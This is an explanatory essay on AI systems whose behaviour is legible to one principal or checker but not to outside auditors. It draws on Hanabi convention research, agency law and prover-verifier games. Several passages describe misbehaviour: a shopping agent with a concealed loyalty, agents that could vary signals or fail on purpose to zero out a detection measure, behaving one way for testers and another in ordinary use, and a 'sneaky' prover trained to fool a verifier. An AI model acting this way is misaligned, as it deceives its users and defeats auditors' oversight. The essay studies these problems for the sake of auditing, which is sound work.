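# AI systems fitted to one overseer and hard for outside auditors to evaluate

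## What it means to be legible to one party and not to another

Developers train current AI systems partly by having a person, or a model standing in for people, score their behaviour, then making high-scoring behaviour more common. After release, many systems keep adjusting to each user through stored notes about that person's habits and wishes. Both processes fit the system to a particular party, usually by design. But the fit can go so far that the system's behaviour makes sense to that party while everyone else has trouble telling whether it is correct, safe or honest. This matters when an outsider, such as a court, an insurer or the other business in a transaction, has to rely on the system or answer for it.

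Suppose a sales manager has used the same AI personal assistant for a year, and it has access to her calendar and company card. She types "usual for Thursday, not the loud one". The assistant books a table for four, moves a phone call, and replies "B, J moved". She immediately understands what it did. Her employer then hires an accountant to check whether the assistant spends company money properly. The accountant can read every message, but he cannot tell who J is, what B stands for, or whether B was a reasonable place to spend the money.

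The manager is the assistant's principal, the person or body whose wishes a system should serve. The word comes from the law of agency, under which an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control (Riedl and Desai, *AI Agents and the Law*, 2025). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in nearly the same sense. Claude's principals are those whose instructions it should weigh and on whose behalf it should act, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. Third parties are not principals, but Claude should still consider their interests.

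An overseer is whoever judges the system's behaviour during training or testing. The manager does a little of this each time she corrects a booking, but raters and automatic checks did most of it earlier, at the company that made the assistant. The accountant is an outside auditor, a third party who evaluates the system without having helped shape it.

The principal does not see everything. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that users have no access to a developer's training data, evaluation procedures or monitoring, and so cannot verify for themselves that an assistant works in their interests. The manager understands her assistant's shorthand, but she may know no more than the accountant does about why it prefers one restaurant to another.

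### Legibility depends on the observer

Legibility is how reliably a given observer can tell, from a system's behaviour, what the system is doing and whether it is doing it correctly. Because legibility depends on the observer, a claim that a system is legible is incomplete unless it says to whom.

Roboticists have a narrower and more exact version of the idea. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. A motion is legible if an observer can infer its goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, an observer who knows the target expects the straight path, but for most of its length that path could lead to either cup. A path that swings wide reveals the target early but looks odd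 to an observer who already knew it. Dragan and colleagues modelled both inferences, from movement to goal and from goal to movement, by assuming that observers expect efficient movement. Their experiments supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict.

The manager set the assistant's goal, so she can predict what it will do. The accountant does not know the goal and has to infer it from the assistant's behaviour, which requires that behaviour to be legible to him. A system can therefore be entirely predictable to its principal and illegible to everyone else. The manager's satisfaction with the assistant is almost no evidence of whether the accountant can infer its goal.

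In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) measured how far two observers diverge over the same behaviour. They studied plans that reveal a goal to a friendly observer and hide it from a hostile one. In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two from factory A and two from factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The friendly observer has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from, while the hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friendly observer has one possible goal left and the hostile observer still has all six. A plan's score is the difference between those two numbers divided by the largest possible difference, which here gives (6 − 1)/5 = 1. If the truck instead takes one package from each factory, the friendly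 observer has four possible goals left, and the score is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The choice of plan sets the size of the gap, but a gap is possible only because the friendly observer has the database. Kulkarni and colleagues note that when both observers sense the same things, there is nothing to trade off.

People talking to each other can become hard for outsiders to follow without intending to. Psychologists study this with a matching task, in which one person describes pictures so that a partner, who cannot see them, can put a duplicate set in the same order. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes an experiment that Schober and Clark published in 1989. The partners matched the pictures almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word but could not speak matched about 80% correctly in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Overhearers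 who came in at the third round did worst, at 68 to 73%, even though they could stop and restart the recording. They had missed the rounds in which the pair worked out what to call things. In the recordings that Wang and colleagues released, pairs used about half as many words in the second round as in the first.

An outside auditor is nearly always a late overhearer. Wang and colleagues tested seven AI models in that role. The best average score in any round was 76.5%, and the models did not consistently improve as they read more conversations by the same pair. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the scores are weak evidence about what an AI auditor could do now, but the task would be a sensible test to give an AI system before using it as an auditor.

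On his research page at Stanford University, Clark explains the effect by saying that speakers design what they say for the people they are addressing. They have no such obligation to bystanders, and may even want to conceal their meaning from them. From his position, the accountant can't tell shorthand from concealment.

### A code with five signals

We can measure exactly how much the accountant is missing by simplifying the assistant. Suppose it reports on every errand with a dot in one of five colours, each with a different meaning: booked, full, too expensive, waiting for a reply, or cancelled. All five meanings are equally common. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match the colours to the meanings, so there are 120 possible codes.

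The manager knows the code and reads every dot correctly. The accountant knows the five meanings but not which colour has which, so he picks one of the 120 possible codes at random. His guess for each colour has a one-in-five chance of being right, so he reads 20% of the messages correctly on average. If the manager decodes one dot for him, he knows that colour and guesses one of the other four correctly on average, which raises his expected accuracy to 40%. Each example of another colour adds 20 percentage points, and after four he knows the whole code because only one meaning is left for the fifth colour.

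So far the accountant's problem is not knowing the code, which the manager could explain in a few minutes. Now suppose one message in five is false and the manager never notices. She sees the dot for "full" and eats elsewhere, even though the restaurant had tables all evening.

| Decoded examples shown | Codes still possible | Messages the accountant reads as the manager does | Facts he gets right when one message in five is false |
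|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24 | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 65% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 80% |

(The last column assumes that when a message is false, each of the four other possible situations is equally likely.) The accountant gets no higher than 80%, the manager's level from the start. Decoded examples beyond the fourth don't help him, because the manager does the decoding and the errors are in her reading. He has to ring the restaurants. If he picks ten messages at random and compares each with what the restaurant tells him, he has an 89% chance of finding at least one false message. With fourteen messages, the chance is 96%.

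He still needs the code for this, because without it any mismatch might be his own misreading. The code lets him understand as much as the manager does, and the phone calls let him learn more than that. Computer scientists make a related distinction between completeness, which is whether a checking procedure accepts right answers, and soundness, which is whether it rejects wrong ones.

These numbers come from a simplified example. Real shorthand has no fixed list of meanings, so no fixed number of examples can cover all of it. Many of the things assistants report also can't be checked with an outside source, the way one could call the restaurant in the example.

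### Five causes and their remedies

Small changes to the dots give five different reasons an outsider may be unable to judge a system. They are worth distinguishing because fixing one does little to fix another.

When the manager and her assistant use the plain code and every message is true, they are relying on private conventions, which are arbitrary but shared rules for what a signal or an action means. They aren't hiding anything or making a mistake. AI agents that learn a card game together can develop similar conventions. To understand the messages, the accountant needs a codebook or enough examples to write one.

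Suppose next that a red dot means "booked" in weeks when the manager is travelling and "cancelled" when she is at home. If the accountant learns the code from four decoded examples from a travelling week, he will confidently misread every red dot in a home week. He lacks the context, which here is her calendar. He also lacks the context for "Not the loud one", which refers to an evening he has no record of.

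The errors that nobody notices come from the overseer's own mistakes. If an overseer approves reports that look fine, and her approval shapes the assistant's behaviour, the assistant drifts towards reports that look fine, whether or not they are accurate. This can happen without anyone intending it. The remedy is evidence from a source the overseer did not supply.

Falsehoods can also follow a pattern that benefits someone. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds one at $425 and another at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. This concealed loyalty is harder to detect than error, because the user got what she asked for within her budget and nothing on the receipt looks wrong. An auditor has to look at the offers the agent passed over and preferably test what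 the agent does without the deal. Random spot checks work poorly if the agent rarely acts on the loyalty. If one message in a hundred is false instead of one in five, the accountant's ten phone calls have less than a 10% chance of catching a false one.

Lastly, somebody else may choose what the accountant sees. If the assistant's maker hands over twenty messages and has picked only true ones, every phone call will confirm the record, and the more he checks, the more convinced he will become. He can't make up for the withheld messages by reasoning better about the ones he has, so he needs the right to draw his own sample.

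The causes can occur together, and treating the wrong one may then do harm. For example, an auditor given a thorough codebook for an agent with a concealed loyalty will feel well informed but be no better able to evaluate the agent.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) draws on economics to make a related division. LaCroix holds that alignment, or getting an AI system to act as people intend, can fail along three axes. It fails on the objectives axis when the goal developers wrote into the system poorly represents what people want, and on the information axis when people cannot observe or verify what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose interests the system serves when interests diverge. Success on one axis does not bring success on the others. A system may therefore be well aligned relative to one principal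 and misaligned relative to another, so evaluators should ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

The overseer's own errors belong mostly on the objectives axis, because approval is being used as a proxy for accuracy. Concealed loyalty belongs on the principals axis, though it also involves a good deal of hidden information. Private conventions, missing context and withheld evidence belong on the information axis. The accountant's case fits rather well with non-verifiability, an information problem LaCroix takes from economics, in which the parties may have seen what happened but a court or regulator cannot confirm it. The axes help explain why problems arise but are too coarse for choosing remedies, since the three problems on the information axis call for remedies as different as a codebook, a calendar and a legal right of access.

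LaCroix also makes the stronger claim that for sufficiently complex objectives, it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is, because any metric good enough to measure the gap between the stated goal and the real one would also be good enough to close it. This seems right about an overall score but too pessimistic about specific failures. The accountant can find out how often the assistant reports that a restaurant is full when it has free tables, even if he can't define what makes a good assistant.

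He may not get the chance, because a company with twenty clean messages to show has little reason to hand over the rest. A forcing function can change that. This is a condition imposed from outside that a system or its maker can meet only by becoming checkable by others. For example, an employer creates one by refusing to reimburse any meal without an itemised receipt. A requirement that the manager be happy with her assistant is not a forcing function, because the assistant can meet it by continuing to use the same shorthand.

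For any particular system, then, we need to know whom it was fitted to, what outsiders could not see, what let them see it again, and what drawbacks that had. The drawbacks are easy to overlook. Spelled-out reports take up the manager's time, and a shared calendar reduces her privacy.

### Should a system answer to its principal alone?

One respectable view, based on loyalty, is that the accountant should not read the assistant at all. Under agency law, as Riedl and Desai describe it, everything an agent does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, fear that AI agents will by default serve the large platform companies that control them instead. Such an agent would know its user as a close friend does, but use that knowledge for someone else's benefit. They want "agent advocates" that run on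 the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud and act only in the user's interests.

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds a reason that applies to any agent able to act. The most important decisions are ones the user never sees, such as which options the agent considered and which provider it chose by default. Small biases in those decisions add up over a long task, even when each step seems to help the user. Seen this way, every extra party with influence over the agent might bias its decisions.

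Privacy is also a reason to limit what outside auditors can see. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), an agent that owed its user the duties of a trustee would not disclose her information to third parties without her explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. An accountant who reads a year of the manager's messages learns about restaurants, but also whom she met and when she was ill.

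Many uses need no third-party check. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about matters within her own life. Someone who keeps a diary or plans a garden with an assistant's help affects nobody who could claim a right to check. The shorthand also saves words. Pairs in the matching task halved their word count in a single round, and an assistant that spelled everything out for an imaginary auditor would lose that saving.

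For the diary these arguments seem to me-and-mine matters decisive; they lose their grip once other people bear the consequences.

Agency law covers third parties as well as principals and agents, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains why. If the rules favoured principals in every respect, a principal could keep the profitable contracts an agent made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with agents. The law addresses this largely by encouraging disclosure. An agent who keeps quiet about acting for someone else can end up owing the money personally, as Riedl and Desai explain, which gives human agents a good reason to speak up. Software has no such reason. Their example is a bot that books restaurant tables so that its owner can resell them. The bot's behaviour is perfectly clear to its owner, but when the diner fails to appear, the restaurant has nobody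 to bill.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve their principals. A principal who would benefit from an illegal act is the wrong person to check whether the agent refuses it.

Sometimes a system harms others even though its principal is sincere. LaCroix discusses software that forecasts crime for police forces. It learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers have patrolled as much as where crime occurs. The forecasts lead police to send more officers to districts that are already heavily policed, where they make more arrests, which then feed the next forecast. The system appears to work from inside the police force. Residents could describe the harm, but they have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

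Even advocates of user-only agents support some outside oversight. Kapoor and colleagues write that "you cannot govern what you cannot identify", and call for credentials that trace an agent's actions to a person or company who can answer for them. They also want agents' transactions to pass through independent servers, called clearinghouses, to catch collusion and fraud. Users who want loyal agents have their own reason to want an auditor. The shopper who paid $450 had no way of learning about the $425 offer. If, as Lange argues, users cannot verify whose interests an assistant serves, they need outside help to find out whether their agent is loyal to them alone.

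Privacy is a better reason to limit what an auditor sees than to have no auditor. A restaurant holding a table for a manager needs to know who will pay if the table stays empty, but it doesn't need the manager's diary. An accountant checking the manager's spending can do most of the work from receipts, as long as the accountant chooses which ones. It is harder when a message makes sense only to someone who knows the private history behind it, because the accountant then can't check the spending without reading that history too.

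## Game-playing agents that learned with a single partner

Private conventions are easiest to study in settings like the cooperative card game Hanabi, where little else can go wrong. The players share one score, so none of them gains by misleading another. Mistaken approval can't affect the result either, because the rules determine whether a move succeeded.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build one stack per colour in ascending order, and they score a point for each card they place, up to 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except her own. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared hint tokens. To give a hint, she names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that fits no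 stack, the players lose one of their three lives, and the game ends when they lose the third.

Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content. If your partner uses a token to point out one green card, she probably wants you to play it. That extra meaning is a convention between the two of you.

### How self-play produces a private code

Developers often train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which one learning program controls every seat and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to high scores. Its first moves are random. Suppose one player hints blue, the other happens to play her leftmost card, and the card happens to fit. The program becomes slightly more likely to play the leftmost card after a blue hint. Hinting blue now tends to score slightly better when the partner's leftmost card is playable and slightly worse when it isn't, so the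 program starts to give the hint more often in the first case. Blue hints therefore begin to predict that the leftmost card is playable, and playing it after a blue hint succeeds more often. After enough games, "blue" means "play your leftmost card", whatever colour that card is.

Nothing in this training loop favours blue over red, or the leftmost card over the second, so another run that starts from different random moves may settle on "blue means discard your oldest card". Each agent plays very well with its own partner, but if the two play each other, the first hints blue to get a card played and the second throws a card away. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case in which one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

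They measured the damage by comparing self-play, where an agent plays with its training partner, to cross-play, where its partner comes from a separate training run. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network's design and its random starting point, and had each pair play 10,000 games.

| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
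| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at how well each agent did with its own partner could not tell that one method produced agents nobody else could play with.

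### Shuffling the colours

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play as a remedy. They introduce it with a simpler game, in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score the full point. When paired with a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers can single out without having met, but agents trained by self-play would never choose it.

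Ordinary self-play searches for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi the relabellings are the ways to permute the colours. There are 120 of them, as many as there were possible codes for the assistant's five coloured dots. During training, each seat simply gets its own random colour scheme in every game.

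Suppose that, in a game with two colours, a hint has to tell the partner whether to play or discard her leftmost card, and the team earns 1 point if she does the right thing. Under a colour code, blue means play and red means discard, which earns 1 in self-play. Other-Play swaps the partner's colours half the time, so she discards on blue and plays on red. The team earns 0 in those games, and the code's average falls to 0.5. Under a pointing rule, the partner plays whichever card a hint touches and discards if it touches none. Suppose this earns only 0.8, because a hint can't always single out the right card. Swapping the colours doesn't change which card a hint touches, so the rule still earns 0.8 in Other-Play. Self-play therefore selects the colour code, while Other-Play selects the pointing rule.

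Other-Play also helped agents play with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so an agent's scores with such similar partners are a poor guide to how well it will play with unfamiliar ones.

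Other-Play accounts for only part of the improvement in cross-play. Training agents to predict which cards were playable, without shuffling, raised cross-play more than shuffling alone did. An agent that acts on facts about the cards has less use for a code. Cross-play stayed low when the researchers trained each agent within a population of partners. The lever game illustrates a possible reason. A population that trains together can agree on one of the 1-point levers as easily as a pair can, so changing partners helps only if the new partners don't share the old convention.

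### Taking conventions out and putting them back

Shuffling the colours does not change a convention in which every colour means the same thing. One Other-Play agent learned that a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card", a rule that is the same under all 120 colour permutations.

A year later, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) tested Other-Play agents from ten training runs in three-player Hanabi. The agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 when the three players came from three different runs. They scored 12.18 when playing with "clone bots" trained to imitate 113,900 games between people. The clone bots scored only 17.46 among themselves, so some of that shortfall is due to their own weak play.

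The two-player results cast more doubt on cross-play as a test of legibility. Other-Play agents scored 21.77 in cross-play but 8.55 with clone bots. Most runs had converged on using number hints to mark playable cards, so the agents played well with one another but poorly with players who did not share that convention. When Hu and colleagues paired them with a bot that used colour hints for this purpose, the score fell to 4.05.

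Off-Belief Learning acts on the inference that makes a private code possible. A code works only if the receiver draws conclusions from her partner's choice of hint, beyond what the hint literally states. The method therefore trains an agent to interpret all past moves as if a fixed strategy, π₀, had made them. At level 1, π₀ moves at random. A green hint from a random player shows that a card is green and nothing more, so "blue means leftmost" can never get started. The agent does assume, however, that everyone will play well from now on, using the strategy it is learning, π₁. Hints are still worth giving, because a competent partner will use the facts in them. The value the agent assigns to a history h of moves and observations is

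V(h) = E over s drawn from B_π₀(h) of [ V_π₁(s) ].

Here B_π₀(h) is the set of possible situations s, weighted by how likely each would be if π₀ had made the past moves, and V_π₁(s) is the expected score from s if everyone then follows π₁.

In a toy game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play agents use the lamp. They earn 10 with about half of all separately trained partners and lose 10 with the others, for whom the lamp means the opposite animal. Off-Belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 with every partner.

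The method then restores conventions one level at a time. Level 2 interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Level-1 agents give useful hints, so a level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Level 3 interprets moves as those of level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has a single solution given the level below, so separate runs should arrive at the same conventions. In two-player Hanabi they nearly did, with level 1 scoring 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and level 4 scoring 24.10 and 23.76. Adding conventions that every run could derive for itself recovered the roughly three points lost by playing without them.

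Clone bots remained difficult partners. In three-player games, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, but no level scored above 14.09 with the clones. Agents can coordinate with one another when they reason their way to the same conventions, but people did not arrive at their conventions through that reasoning.

### Measuring what an outsider cannot read

A low cross-play score shows that a private convention exists, but not where it is. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) propose a measure that needs only a record of the games. They calculate each played card's chance of failing, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then subtract the actual failure rate from the average of those chances.

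In their worked example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. Given the cards in view, the card could be any of eight, one of which is a red 2 and two of which are blue 4s. The literal chance of failure is therefore 5/8. A team that keeps making such plays and rarely fails must be getting information from another source.

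In 425 online games between people, the literal calculation predicted that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. The gap was 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners and −0.6 points in 4,900 simulated games between simple rule-based agents. Most of those agents played only cards that were certain to fit. People took about the same literal risks with each of three AI partners, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that chose hints without considering what the person would do next, and 14.4% of the time with one that reasoned about intentions. Among Off-Belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, as expected from the method's design.

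This can show an auditor that he is missing some of the messages' meaning before he has decoded any of them. Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games, the gap is zero if the deck is fairly shuffled, players use only what the game shows them, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. But a gap doesn't prove that there is a code, since a partner who simply prefers to point out playable cards also produces one. A zero gap doesn't rule out a code either. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was close to zero only because a large negative gap on cards no hint had touched offset positive gaps elsewhere. The calculation also needs an exact account of what each message literally implies and a clear record of success or failure, which are available in Hanabi but not for the manager's messages to her assistant.

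Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, locate the conventions by sorting plays according to the situation in which they occur. One rule accounted for three quarters of the gap at level 5. When a partner hinted a card's colour, the agent often played it at once, although the hint didn't reveal its number. Based on the hints' literal content, these plays had a 41.1% chance of failing, but only 0.8% failed. An outsider with enough games can therefore recover the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable.

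After a colour hint touched one card, people sometimes played a different card that no hint had touched, which the agents almost never did. Based on the hints' literal meaning, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The pattern matches the "finesse", a move that a community of Hanabi players publishes and teaches. An observer who knew only the rules would find the move baffling but could look it up.

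The same researchers tried removing conventions from trained agents. Blocking level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint lowered their average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, with the same meaning. When the researchers blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap, the score fell by 1.84 points, but the losses from blocking each one separately totalled only 0.77, apparently because each single block left other routes open. The agents did not retrain after the blocks, so these figures don't show how well they could have adapted. Still, if an overseer forbids one private signal, the agents may just convey the same information another way.

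### Giving agents the convention in writing

Publishing a convention leaves it in place and lets outsiders learn it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can learn and use a published convention. Their coding agents are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each had up to two hours to write a Hanabi-playing program that would cooperate well with independently written partners, and could test it only in self-play. The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions and no access to the other runs. In one condition, the agents also received the first level of the Hanabi community's published conventions.

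The outside partner was the Will-Hanabi bot, which community members built and which follows those conventions. It scores 21.05 with itself.

| Agent | Cross-play with separate runs of the same method | Score with the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the written conventions | 19.43 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with them | 21.11 | 19.98 |
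| Claude Fable 5.1, without the written conventions | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with them | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.97 |

Off-Belief agents coordinate almost perfectly with one another but were nearly useless to a bot that followed a public convention. A few pages of documentation brought the language models' programs close to that bot's own standard. The models earned 83 to 89% of the points on a recall test, so they probably knew some of the conventions already, which may explain part of their lead without the documents. The documents mainly helped with partners that used the conventions. They made much less difference with a second set of partners, bots trained on human games, and slightly lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score.

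The last row of the table shows a hybrid agent, a neural network that Chirra and colleagues trained by self-play with a penalty whenever its move differed from the written program's. It scored 24.28 in self-play, a quarter of a point below the best pure self-play agents in the comparison. In Hanabi, then, an agent can follow a convention that outsiders can look up and still score almost as well.

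Greater capability does not by itself make agents specialise to their own partners. In a cooperative cooking game, researchers told some agents to maximise their score with copies of themselves and others to maximise their score with strangers. Among agents told to play with copies, stronger models scored higher with those copies, but their scores dropped more with partners from other runs. When the instruction was to play with strangers, stronger models cooperated better with them.

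### What a complete record gives an auditor

Schober and Clark's overhearers did worse than the person addressed even when they heard every word, which suggests that complete logs will leave an auditor somewhat behind the people who took part. Overhearers are at a disadvantage because partners keep talking until they have evidence that they understand each other, as Wang and colleagues explain, and then move on. An overhearer may understand a description early, late or never, and the partners don't wait for him. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes overhearers as passively consuming an understanding that the participants actively build. An auditor reading the logs has all the words but can't ask the participants to clarify them.

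More encouragingly, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), showed people transcripts from a similar matching game and asked which of 12 abstract pictures the players were describing. These outsiders were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. For a further experiment, the researchers chose ten games with strong private shorthand. Reading a game's transcripts in their original order roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with reading them shuffled. Having been a player raised the odds about another fourfold, although the players may also have tried harder. An auditor should therefore want logs that start at the beginning and keep their order, as well as a way to question the system.

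Outsiders can partly understand human shorthand because it grows out of ordinary words. Boyce and colleagues found that descriptions were harder for outsiders to understand the further they strayed from what other groups said about the pictures. A Hanabi agent trained from scratch has no ordinary meanings to stray from, so a newcomer has no basis for guessing what the agent's partner is meant to do on hearing "blue". The manager's "not the loud one" is probably closer to the human case.

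But the newcomer in cross-play is in a worse position than an auditor. It has to act at once, with no history of the other agent's games, and three misreadings can end the game. An auditor can take a month, look at both hands, and replay any position. In the Other-Play study, Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each of several agents, tabulated how often each move followed each hint, and could then work out roughly what some hints meant. An auditor can also use the score to judge how well the team plays without understanding any of its hints. A cross-play score of 2.52 therefore proves that a convention is private, but not that an audit would fail.

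These agents also hide nothing, because training rewards them only for points and gives them no reason to change their code when someone is watching. The simple table works because the code doesn't change. Agents that benefited from concealment could vary their signals, or fail on purpose often enough to bring the convention gap back to zero. Hanabi is therefore very weak evidence about concealed loyalty, though it is good evidence about private conventions.

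Within those limits, both remedies work if the outsider is a real outsider. Changing partners during training removes conventions that the new partners don't share. The final test should then use a partner produced by a different method, much as one would test a model on raters whose judgments did not train it. Publishing the convention requires a check that the agent follows it, which can be done by pairing the agent with a partner that knows only the published rules. This test can also push the agent to follow the published convention, because an agent that depends on an unpublished code will score badly. The agent could still pass by using the public code with the tester and a private one with its usual partner. This is plausible, since Chirra and colleagues found programs that noticed when a partner departed from a convention and adjusted to a new one. To rule it out, an auditor would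 need records of the agent's ordinary games as well as the test.

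## A model trained to satisfy one checker

Hanabi agents develop private codes with partners who learn to read them. A language model's writing can become hard to read simply because nothing in its training depends on anyone reading it. Developers often train models on problems with known answers, using a program that checks only the final answer. That program is then the only overseer, and it accepts any working that ends in the right answer.

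In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested how this training affects a model's written working and whether a second, weaker model could keep it readable. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems, such as how much two flatmates each owe for paint. The problems were easy, so if an adult couldn't tell whether a solution was right, the mathematics was probably not the reason.

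### Training on answers alone

In the baseline experiment, the model wrote out its working and gave a final number. A program awarded 1 point if the number was right and 0 if it was wrong, and training made the model more likely to repeat whatever it had written before a right answer. If a rambling page ended in the right number, training reinforced the rambling along with the arithmetic. Only a small penalty for straying from the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, pushed the text back towards ordinary prose.

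The model became more accurate during training. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper and received no feedback on their judgments. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them, but they became slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where an outside check is most useful.

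The study shows that checking became more laborious, not that it became impossible, since a patient reader with an hour might have done better. The model concealed nothing, and the grader made no mistakes about the answers. The problem is closest to a private convention that the model shares with nobody.

### Completeness and soundness

A solution is easy to check if a reader accepts it when it is right and would not accept a similar one that is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues turned this into two conditions. Let h be a helpful prover, a model that tries to write correct solutions. Let v be a verifier, which reads a problem x and a solution and returns a score from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Let correct(x, z) equal 1 if solution z ends in the right answer to x, and 0 otherwise.

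Completeness: for every x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.

Soundness: for every prover s in the family H and every x, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

A verifier that accepts everything can meet the first condition but completely fails the second, soundness, while one that rejects everything is sound but useless. The family H contains models of the same kind as the helpful prover, so soundness means no such model could fool the verifier, even if it tried.

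Because nobody can test every possible deceiver and no real verifier is perfect, Kirchner and colleagues looked for a helpful prover that was usually right and a verifier that withstood a limited set of attacks.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

They trained both models with a version of the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. One language model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. Both have to convince the verifier, the helpful prover with correct solutions and the "sneaky" prover with wrong ones.

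In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. Both models return to their original state at the start of the next round, so only the growing collection of solutions carries over, including wrong ones that fooled earlier verifiers. The prover and the verifier train on different problems.

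The prover's reward depends on how a solution's verifier score V compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Call the difference V′. If V′ is above zero, the reward is

R = c × r × V′,

where c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1 whatever the answer.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions, with verifier scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2, which average 0.5. (In training, these scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1.)

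| Solution | Final answer | Verifier score V | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | Wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Right | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1 | −1 |

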